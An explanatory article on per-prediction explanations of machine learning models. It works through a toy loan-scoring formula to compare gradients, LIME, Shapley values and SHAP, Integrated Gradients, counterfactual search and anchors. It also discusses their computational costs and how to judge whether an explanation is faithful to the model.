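# Technical feasibility of per-prediction explanations for complex machine learning models

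## What is an explanation of a single prediction?

A per-prediction explanation, or local explanation, is an account of why a machine learning model gave one particular output, rather than how the model behaves overall. The usual example is a loan applicant asking why a bank's software scored their application too low for approval. Patients can ask the same about a flagged scan, and job seekers about a filter that rejected their CV. Computer scientists were already working on the problem in the 1980s, when much decision software followed hand-written rules. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a revival of this work that began once designers noticed how little people trusted the newer systems.

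### Four meanings of "why?"

The applicant may want to know which inputs affected the decision, such as income or missed payments, or what change would have led to approval. An applicant who suspects a mistake wants to know whether the decision was right. An applicant who accepts that the bank applied its rule correctly can still ask whether the rule is justified, for instance whether a bank should hold an old missed phone bill against anyone.

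Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, listed three aims an explanation can serve for its recipient: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result next time. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. The list omits the question about the rule itself, which Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call justification. This question concerns the use of the model on everybody, and part of the evidence for justification is the model's overall track record, which experts have to compile and an ordinary applicant cannot check. Huang and Grote also distinguish recourse, which means changing a future decision, from contestation, in which the applicant wants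 the bank to revoke a decision it has already made.

One explanation rarely serves all of these purposes. Suppose a hiring model rejected a candidate who would have reached the interview with one more internship, and would also have reached it if they had been white. The candidate can find another internship but can't change their race, yet only the explanation about race gives grounds for demanding a new decision. Huang and Grote also point out that a person seeking recourse accepts the model's decision as given, while a person contesting it suspects an error, which the institution may have reasons to hide.

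Even the simplest explanation of a prediction, a list of the inputs that mattered, involves a comparison. Miller found in the philosophical and psychological literature that people ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that they expect one or two selected causes in reply, hardly ever the complete set. They usually leave the alternative unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that the money was there. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner had wondered why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, tested how people infer the unstated alternative. About 50 participants read 15 short stories and picked what the asker of a why-question had in mind, while three other groups of similar size judged the same alternatives in other ways. The picks correlated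 most strongly with what people thought could have happened instead (0.82), and less strongly with what most resembled the actual event (0.62) or what they had expected beforehand (0.58).

Software that gives reasons for thousands of credit refusals needs a comparison fixed in advance, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline changes the reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that takes the gap between a declined applicant's score and the scores of applicants who passed, and divides it among the characteristics in the credit record. Changing only the comparison group, to passing applicants with more similar histories of late payment, made revolving credit (card balances and the like) the largest contributor.

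### A loan model small enough to read

In machine learning, a model is a computation that turns facts about a case, called features, into a prediction. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit past cases, such as loans that customers repaid or failed to repay. The output is often a score, which a bank, for example, compares with a threshold to make a decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) writes the model as a function *f* that takes a person's features *x* and returns a number *f*(*x*). Loan approval requires *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold.

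Here is a loan model with two features, income in thousands of euros and the number of missed payments:

score = income × (1 − 0.2 × missed payments)

The bank approves applications that score at least 31. An applicant with an income of 40 and two missed payments scores 40 × (1 − 0.4) = 24, so the bank refuses the application.

No bank would lend on this formula, but it meets the strictest standard of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). That standard, simulatability, requires that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in reasonable time. This makes the toy model useful for checking explanation methods. A reader can test any method's explanation of this refusal by changing the income or the missed payments and redoing the arithmetic.

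Someone who reads the formula also learns things they didn't ask about. How much a missed payment lowers the score depends on income, with a drop of 8 points at an income of 40 and 16 points at an income of 80. The formula also has a flaw. With six missed payments the bracket becomes negative, so a higher income would lower the score, and the bank should not apply the formula to anyone with more than five.

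*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes global interpretability, knowing the general patterns in a model, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. For the toy model, "Each missed payment takes off a fifth of the income" is a global statement, and "Two missed payments brought this applicant from 40 down to 24" is a local one. The distinction hardly matters for a model this small, because the local statement follows immediately from the global one, but it matters a great deal when nobody can state the global pattern.

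Even a fully readable formula only partly explains why the applicant was refused. It shows which inputs counted and which changes would have led to approval. Whether the refusal was right depends partly on facts outside the formula. If one of the two missed payments was the bank's clerical error, the correct score is 32 and the applicant should have been approved. The formula also doesn't show that people who miss payments default more often, or why the threshold is 31 rather than 25.

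### Why real models resist reading

The models that banks and hospitals want to use are often far larger. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a prediction at the end of each branch, and a person can read a small one. Gradient boosting, a common method for tabular data such as credit records, adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) shows why the result is hard to read. A tree six questions deep has up to 2⁶ = 64 end points, each of which amounts to a rule, so 500 such trees can have up to 32,000 rules. Such ensembles are attractive because they are more accurate. On survey data about household income, the 500-tree ensemble accounted for 55% of the variation in new cases, compared with 28% for a single tree.

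To trace the prediction for one applicant, a reader can skip most of the rules, because each tree sends the applicant down a single branch. That still leaves 500 branches with up to six questions each, so the reader may have to check up to 3,000 comparisons and then add 500 numbers. The statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests (another kind of tree ensemble), called untangling the vote of just 100 trees "a Herculean task". *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that when consumer lenders moved from traditional scorecards to boosted trees, they lost the table of coefficients they could hand to a regulator.

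Deep networks are still larger. Ordinary language models have billions of parameters, the numbers set during training, and Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. A person reading one parameter per second would need almost 89,000 years to read them all. Size is more of an obstacle here than the type of model. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

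Interactions between features make a large model harder to understand, because a person cannot look up the effect of each feature separately. The toy model has only one interaction, between income and missed payments, but it means that a missed payment has no fixed effect on the prediction. In a boosted credit model, the effect of heavy card use can vary with payment history, the age of the credit file and other features. Twenty features form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. The trained model may use only a small share of them, but a reader does not know in advance which.

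Interactions and jagged decision rules can also make the inferences that people draw without noticing wrong. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would do as well, and that the advice will still hold two years later, when she has saved the money and is 34. In the toy model, the first kind of assumption is safe for applicants with fewer than five missed payments, because more income always raises their score. In a random forest, both assumptions can fail, and the applicant can't tell from the advice alone which sort of model the bank uses.

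Some inputs, unlike income, also carry no meaning on their own. A pixel in a chest scan is a brightness value at one point, and a doctor learns nothing from hearing that a particular pixel was bright. Lipton notes that a model's parts can have intuitive explanations only if its inputs do too, which rules out anonymous or heavily processed features, however simple the model's arithmetic.

### The exact printout

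In one sense, an explanation of any prediction is always available, because an engineer can record every operation the computer carried out. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) describe the extreme case, which is to dump the contents of memory at every instruction or, for a neural network, print every weight and every activation (the intermediate values for that input). Such a record is exact, but they judge it neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful for anything but trivial problems. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of what the law requires in a 2025 case about a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of all the steps is concise and intelligible enough.

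A usable explanation therefore has to leave things out, and this can make it wrong. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point. For the refused applicant, one explanation that fits is "The bank refuses everyone with two or more missed payments." It sounds plausible but is false of the model, because an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 60 scores 36 and gets the loan.

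That sentence is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to a person, and faithful to the degree that it is true of the model's actual behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) treats the two as independent and gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case, presumably worse than one that makes no sense and puts the judge on guard. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes faithfulness from the correctness of the decision, since an explanation can describe a mistaken refusal with complete accuracy.

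Engineers can get an explanation shorter than the printout in two broad ways. They can build an interpretable model, whose computation is simple enough to serve as the explanation, as with the loan formula. Such an explanation is intrinsic to the model. Or they can train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate procedure to it, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in *Interpretable machine learning* that restricting the model to simple forms can reduce predictive accuracy, while a post-hoc procedure leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe imperfectly what the model learned. The person who receives the explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

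A minute of arithmetic is enough to check faithfulness in the toy model, but nobody can directly observe a language model's reasoning. Researchers instead use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

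### Three tests of feasibility

Several groups have tried to spell out what a good explanation needs, and their lists overlap. Phillips and colleagues ask that an explanation exist, that its recipient understand it and that it reflect the system's process correctly; they add that a system should operate only within the limits of its design. Murdoch and colleagues want the model to fit the data, the explanation to fit the model, and the result to be relevant to a particular audience. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites a minimum standard under which an explanation is faithful, understandable and useful for the user's goals. For the question of feasibility these lists reduce to three tests:

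1. Can anyone produce an explanation of this prediction, for this kind of model and at a bearable cost?
2. Is the explanation true of the model?
3. Does it serve the purpose for which the person asked?

The rule about two missed payments is easy to produce, but it is false. The memory dump is true, but if the model is large, no applicant can use it. Whether an explanation serves its purpose also depends on which "why?" the person had in mind. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend judging explanations, where possible, by how well people do the actual task with their help, such as spotting errors or reducing discrimination. An applicant who plans to pay on time and apply again next year may need only a truthful statement that missed payments lowered the score. The same statement gives the applicant with the clerical error a place to start looking, but it offers almost nothing to someone who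 thinks banks should not count missed payments at all.

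## How do post-hoc methods produce an explanation?

Post-hoc methods measure how a model's output changes when its input changes. The refused loan applicant, with an income of 40 and two missed payments, scored 24 and needed 31. A programmer can change the two inputs slightly, replace them with another customer's, or search for the smallest change that would get the loan approved. These procedures give different kinds of answer, and the loan formula is short enough to check each by hand.

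Most of the methods below return a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its share of the prediction. Counterfactual search returns a changed input, and the anchors method returns a rule. Several methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only require running the model on new inputs, not access to its parameters.

### Gradients

The gradient of a model at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. For the applicant, the slope for income is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 points per thousand euros, and the slope for missed payments is −0.2 × 40 = −8 points per payment.

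These numbers are accurate, but they measure how sensitive the score is to each feature, not each feature's share of the score. To get shares, a user can multiply each slope by the value of its feature, as people do with the coefficients of a linear model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point and traces the idea to Baehrens and colleagues (2010) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013). Here the products are 0.6 × 40 = 24 for income and −8 × 2 = −16 for missed payments, which add up to 8, although the score is 24.

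A slope also describes the model's behavior only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the feature zero importance even though the output depends entirely on it. Decision trees are flat almost everywhere because their output changes only at a few thresholds. The bank's yes-or-no decision is also flat, since a few more euros of income leave the applicant far below 31.

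In image networks, the slopes can also vary a lot between nearly identical pictures. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes as an add-on to other gradient methods. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes an attribution map for each and averages the maps.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. The procedure has five steps:

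1. Divide the input into parts that mean something to a person, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

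LIME fits a simple model g by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the complex model and π(z) is the weight of copy z. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets.

Four neighbours are enough to imitate the fit on the loan model. They have incomes of 35 or 45, each paired with one or three missed payments. At an income of 35, the scores are 28 with one missed payment and 14 with three. At 45, they are 36 and 18. All four neighbours get equal weight because they are equally far from the applicant. The best linear fit has slopes of 0.6 per thousand euros and −8 per missed payment, the same as the gradient, and it misses each score by one point.

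A wider neighbourhood could include incomes of 40 and 80, each with zero and with two missed payments, again with equal weights. The scores are 40 and 24 at the lower income and 80 and 48 at the higher one. The slopes become 0.8 and −12, the errors grow to four points, and the fitted model gives the applicant 20 points instead of 24. Each missed payment now appears to lower the score by 50% more, because the neighbours include richer people, who lose more points per missed payment.

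The method does not determine the right width. Wachter and colleagues describe a trade-off in such local models between accuracy, ease of understanding and the size of the region where the approximation holds. They found that even in a model with only one feature, the estimated importance of that feature could vary widely. The copies are also random, so a second run can return different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns LIME users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

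The choice of parts in the first step also limits what LIME can explain. As Ribeiro and colleagues note, if a model labels a photo "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of patches can show that. But the method can be very useful to a developer. The researchers applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

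### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values divide a total, so they must add up to it, whereas LIME's coefficients need not add up to any particular value. They come from a 1953 result in game theory by Lloyd Shapley. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a company whose profit is known for every possible subset of its staff. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that employee joins, taken over all the orders in which the staff could arrive.

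For a prediction, features take the place of employees. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest count as missing. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orderings, so each has a weight of one half.

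Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that LIME and five other methods also explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, and that LIME returns Shapley values when its regression uses particular weights. Those weights are largest for copies missing almost all or almost none of the features.

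The formula requires defining "missing", since a loan model can't run without an income. The simplest approach is to take missing values from one reference case, called the baseline. Suppose the bank uses a customer with an income of 50 and no missed payments, who scores 50. The applicant scores 24, so the features must account for 24 − 50 = −26 points. If the income changes first, from 50 to 40, the score falls to 40. If the missed payments change first, from none to two, the score falls to 50 × 0.6 = 30.

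| Order of changes | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 − 50 = −10 | 24 − 40 = −16 |
| Missed payments first | 24 − 30 = −6 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −8 | −18 |

If the baseline is instead someone who barely got the loan, with an income of 32, no missed payments and a score of 32, the total to divide is 24 − 32 = −8. Changing the income first again gives an intermediate score of 40, and changing the missed payments first gives one of 32 × 0.6 = 19.2.

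| Order of changes | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 40 − 32 = +8 | 24 − 40 = −16 |
| Missed payments first | 24 − 19.2 = +4.8 | 19.2 − 32 = −12.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +6.4 | −14.4 |

Income previously counted against the applicant and now counts in their favour, because they earn less than a comfortable customer but more than a marginal one. The applicant, the model and the method have not changed, and each set of numbers is correct for its own comparison.

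Some baselines are clearly bad. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model in which sex is one of the features and the baseline sets every feature to zero. Being male gets an attribution of zero if the programmer coded men as 0 and −10 if the programmer coded men as 1, even though the prediction is the same. For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that the explanation leaves those features out. They concede that choosing a baseline and understanding its effect on the result is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

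### What the axioms guarantee

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only way to divide the total that meets certain requirements, called axioms. The standard list has four, which Sundararajan and Najmi restate for models:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
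- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Symmetry is needed to rule out methods that always change the features in the same order. In the first loan calculation, always changing the income first would give −10 and −16, which also add up to −26, and an unused feature would still get zero. Lundberg and Lee used a different list of three properties and argued that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in which the model multiplies three features that all equal 1. A fixed order gives all the credit to the last feature and still satisfies all three properties.

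Symmetry also determines how to divide an interaction between features. In the first calculation, lowering only the income reduces the prediction by 10 points, and adding only the missed payments reduces it by 20. Making both changes reduces it by 26 points, not 30, because missed payments have a smaller effect when income is lower. The Shapley calculation splits the 4-point difference equally between the two features, which changes −10 to −8 and −20 to −18. This split is fair in the sense of the axioms, but a person who sees only the final numbers can't tell that the features interact.

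The axioms apply to a v that has already been chosen. They do not determine which baseline to use, or whether to use a single baseline at all, and both loan calculations satisfy all of them. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many versions in use make the uniqueness result meaningless. They prove a new uniqueness result for the single-baseline version, using further axioms, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

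### Filling in missing features

Any single baseline is somewhat arbitrary, so many users average over a population instead. The marginal approach fills in the missing features with values from randomly chosen people. The conditional approach uses only people who match the applicant on the features that are present.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Half of a bank's customers have an income of 60, no missed payments and a brand A phone. The other half match the applicant, with an income of 40, two missed payments and a brand B phone. The loan formula does not use phone brand. The average score is (60 + 24) / 2 = 42 and the applicant's score is 24, so the explanation must divide 24 − 42 = −18 points among the features.

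Under the marginal approach, the average score with only the income present is (40 + 24) / 2 = 32, and with only the missed payments present it is (36 + 24) / 2 = 30. Income gets half of (32 − 42) + (24 − 30), which is −8. Missed payments get half of (30 − 42) + (24 − 32), which is −10, and the phone gets zero. But the scores of 40 and 36 are for combinations that nobody in this population has, namely an income of 40 with no missed payments and an income of 60 with two missed payments.

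The conditional approach avoids such people. Any one of the three features identifies the applicant's group, and everyone in that group scores 24. Each feature therefore gets −6, a third of the total, including the phone, which the model never uses.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, point out that the same property can reveal a model that relies on a sensitive feature indirectly, through features correlated with it. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the world from the data.

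They tested this on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and set the features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test was biased towards that ranking, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change from moving it to or from its average. In another experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The conditional values identified more of the 40, because they also assigned credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

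The conditional approach is also harder to compute. Few people share an exact income, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an applicant shares no feature value with anyone else in the data, a direct calculation gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model. Users therefore have to estimate which values tend to occur together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this with large models pre-trained on tables.

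The name SHAP covers both the conditional and marginal approaches. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages, then proposed treating the features as independent to make the calculation practical, which amounts to the marginal approach. The 2026 work on tabular foundation models describes the conditional form as standard. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also prefers it, arguing that the alternatives overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistics. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists the conditional form's drawbacks as heavier computation and credit for features without influence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs the SHAP software both ways on US census data. Anyone who receives "SHAP values" therefore needs to know which approach and which population produced them.

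### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed Integrated Gradients for deep networks, as a repair for the flat spots that defeat plain gradients. The method also compares the input with a baseline, but it moves all features together, in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and collects the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. From the comfortable customer to the applicant, income goes from 50 to 40 and missed payments go from 0 to 2. The slope for income falls steadily from 1 to 0.6 along the line and averages 0.8, so income's attribution is −10 × 0.8 = −8. The slope for missed payments goes steadily from −10 to −8 and averages −9, so the attribution for missed payments is 2 × −9 = −18.

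These are also the Shapley values, as is always the case when the model is a product of two features. For other functions, the two methods can give different results. Suppose a score is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it alone determines the score, while the Shapley calculation gives each number half. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

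A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. The attributions should add up to the difference between the two scores, which is −26 for the loan, so the user can check whether there were enough steps. If the program evaluates the slopes at the end of each step, one step gives a total of −22, two steps give −24 and twenty give −25.8.

The usual baseline for images is a black picture. The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a pixel that is already black always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network responds to its darkness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan prefer black because it contains no objects and tends to give clean attribution maps. They found that attributions concentrated on the edges of lesions in a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, and that the name "Charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question in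 a network that classified questions.

### Why an attribution is not a what-if

If the applicant's income rose to 50, the score would rise by 6 points, from 24 to 50 × 0.6 = 30, and the bank would still refuse the loan because of the two missed payments. Readers may naturally infer from "income: −8" that the higher income would add 8 points, which would bring the score to 32 and get the loan.

The error comes from averaging. The drop in income from 50 to 40 lowers the score by 10 points for someone with no missed payments and by 6 for someone with two, like the applicant. The −8 is the average of these effects, but only the 6-point drop applies to the applicant. The other baseline is also misleading, because it gives income a value of +6.4, which might suggest that the applicant's income is no obstacle, even though a higher income would be enough to get the loan.

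The plain gradient gets this case right (24 + 10 × 0.6 = 30) because the score rises in a straight line with income. If the applicant also had one fewer missed payment, the gradient would predict 24 + 6 + 8 = 38, but the true score would be 50 × 0.8 = 40. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for richer models such as neural networks, a positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients value does not in general imply that raising the feature raises the output.

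### Counterfactual search

A person who wants to know what would have changed the decision can search for it directly. Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and look for a new input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the actual input. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Any optimiser that can train the model can also do this search, because the mathematics is the same except that the input changes and the model's parameters stay fixed. Starting from several random points can lead to several different counterfactuals.

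If only the income changes, reaching the target score of 31 requires an income of 31 / 0.6 ≈ 51.7. If only the missed payments change, it requires 1.125 of them, since 40 × (1 − 0.225) = 31, but the number of missed payments must be whole. For features with only a few possible values, Wachter and colleagues fix each allowed value in a separate run and keep the closest result. The applicant would have scored 32 with one missed payment instead of two, and 31 with an income of about 51.7. Neither fact is a plan yet, because the applicant cannot undo a missed payment.

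The search returns the closest change first, so the result depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies among people, and adding up the results. If the deviation is 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, the extra income is 11.7 / 10 = 1.17 away and the change in missed payments is closer, at 1. If incomes vary more, with a deviation of 15, the extra income is only 0.78 away and comes first. At a bank where most customers have never missed a payment, the median absolute deviation of missed payments is zero, so the program can't calculate this distance without dividing by zero.

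A poorly chosen distance measure can produce absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the changes for one student included raising the college grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With their preferred distance, the same student needed only a better exam score, 34.9 instead of 18.3. For both black students in the sample, the changes included changing their race to white, which shows that the network used race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

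For images, the same search can find changes that people barely see but that completely change a network's label. Computer scientists call these adversarial perturbations and mostly study them as attacks. Such a change is a true counterfactual, but it gives a doctor no usable reason for a diagnosis. Wachter and colleagues therefore held that counterfactuals were not yet reliable as explanations of images.

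### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that gives conditions sufficient to keep a model's decision the same, whereas a counterfactual shows what would change it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed the method in *Anchors*, partly because their own LIME does not show which other inputs an explanation applies to. In a review containing "not bad", LIME may report that "not" is a positive word, and a reader may then wrongly expect it to be positive in "not good". The anchor for that review is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model almost always predicts a positive opinion.

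"Almost always" usually means that at least 95% of the altered cases satisfying a rule receive the same prediction as the original. This share is the rule's precision. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule, estimates the precision of adding each available condition by running the model on random cases, and keeps the best candidate. It stops once there is enough evidence that the precision is above the requirement. Ideally it would return the rule with the widest coverage, but *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that the standard software looks for the shortest rule instead, because calculating coverage can be computationally intensive.

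For the refused applicant, "income of at most 50 and at least two missed payments" is a perfect anchor, since nobody who meets both conditions can score more than 30. The shorter rule "at least two missed payments" has exceptions among high earners, but it qualifies as an anchor if the model refuses at least 95% of the sampled applicants with two or more missed payments. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on where the samples come from, and it would fail at a bank with richer customers.

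Ribeiro and colleagues found that, on data from LendingClub, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for their model to predict a bad loan. For middling scores, the rule also needed the loan amount, and they expect cases close to the decision boundary to need longer rules. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, adds that the method must divide continuous features such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no rule if the precision requirement is too strict.

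### Costs and current software

The methods differ in the access they require and in how often they have to run the model.

| Method | Needs | Returns | Computation for one explanation | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A model with slopes, and access to them | One slope per feature | One pass forward and one back | Whether to multiply by feature values; noise, for SmoothGrad |
| LIME | Ability to run the model | A few coefficients | Often thousands of runs | Readable parts, number of features and samples, distance, width |
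| Shapley values, SHAP | Ability to run the model; a baseline or population | One share per feature | 2ⁿ sets of features if exact | Baseline or population, marginal or conditional, approximation |
| Integrated Gradients | A model with slopes, and access to them; a baseline | One share per feature | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | Baseline, number of steps |
| Counterfactual search | Usually slopes | One or more changed inputs | One or more optimisation runs | Target, distance, features to hold fixed |
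| Anchors | Ability to run the model; a source of altered cases | An if-then rule | Many runs for each candidate rule | Required precision, ranges, how to alter cases |

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have about a million combinations, and filling in the missing values from 100 different people for each combination takes more than 100 million runs of the model. General-purpose software therefore samples some of the combinations and approximates the values. Chen, Covert and colleagues counted 24 algorithms for the task in 2022 and report that those written for one type of model are much faster. Such algorithms exist for linear models, tree ensembles and deep networks, but they may involve further choices that the user doesn't see. For example, Sundararajan and Najmi could not tell from the paper on an early version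 for trees how it filled in missing features, and had to find out from Lundberg by email.

The time a sampling method needs depends mostly on how long the model takes to make one prediction. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 samples took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for an image network. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar spread for Anchors. On a server with four graphics processors, an explanation took an average of 0.18 seconds for boosted trees that predicted income, 61 seconds for an image classifier, and 513 seconds for Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, when it judged whether a film review was positive.

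Yu and colleagues reduced the time for Llama 3 to 59 seconds by storing rules from earlier explanations and adapting them to new texts. The average rule grew from 4.3 words to 5.4, and coverage fell from 10% to 9% of the altered texts. They still list LIME, SHAP and anchors among the prominent model-agnostic methods. The open-source Python library Alibi offers anchors for tables, text and images, according to its *Anchors* page. For a bank with boosted trees, computing time is hardly an obstacle to explaining every refusal. It still can be for large language models, and users of paid services are also charged for each of the thousands of runs.

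## Do the explanations match what the model does?

Checking whether an attribution accurately describes the model can take much more work than computing it. Unlike the loan formula, a boosted ensemble or a deep network usually has no known correct explanation to compare the attribution with. Maratea and Ferone argue in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models* (2021) that this leaves only indirect checks, such as whether an explanation is coherent and also holds for neighbouring cases.

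Human experts can't supply the correct explanation either. A radiologist knows where the disease is on a scan, but not which part of the scan the network relied on. *Position* (2026) describes a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven methods for highlighting parts of the image did significantly worse than radiologists. The methods may have highlighted parts the network didn't rely on, or the network may have relied on the wrong parts. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey warn in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that comparisons with human annotations mix up plausibility and faithfulness.

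An explanation is unfaithful only if it describes the model incorrectly. People often compare the outputs of several methods, or run one method again. Differences are worth investigating, but they don't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Two methods may differ because they are designed to answer different questions. One method's results may vary because it uses random samples, or because the model really does treat two similar cases differently.

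### When two methods disagree

For the refused loan applicant, income has a gradient of +0.6 but a Shapley value of −8 when the comfortable customer is the baseline. Multiplying each feature's gradient by its value ranks income first (24, versus −16 for missed payments), while the Shapley values rank missed payments first (−18, versus −8 for income). Every number is correct, but the methods differ on both the sign for income and the order of the features.

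Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how common such conflicts are in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. They cared about the top features, their order and their signs.

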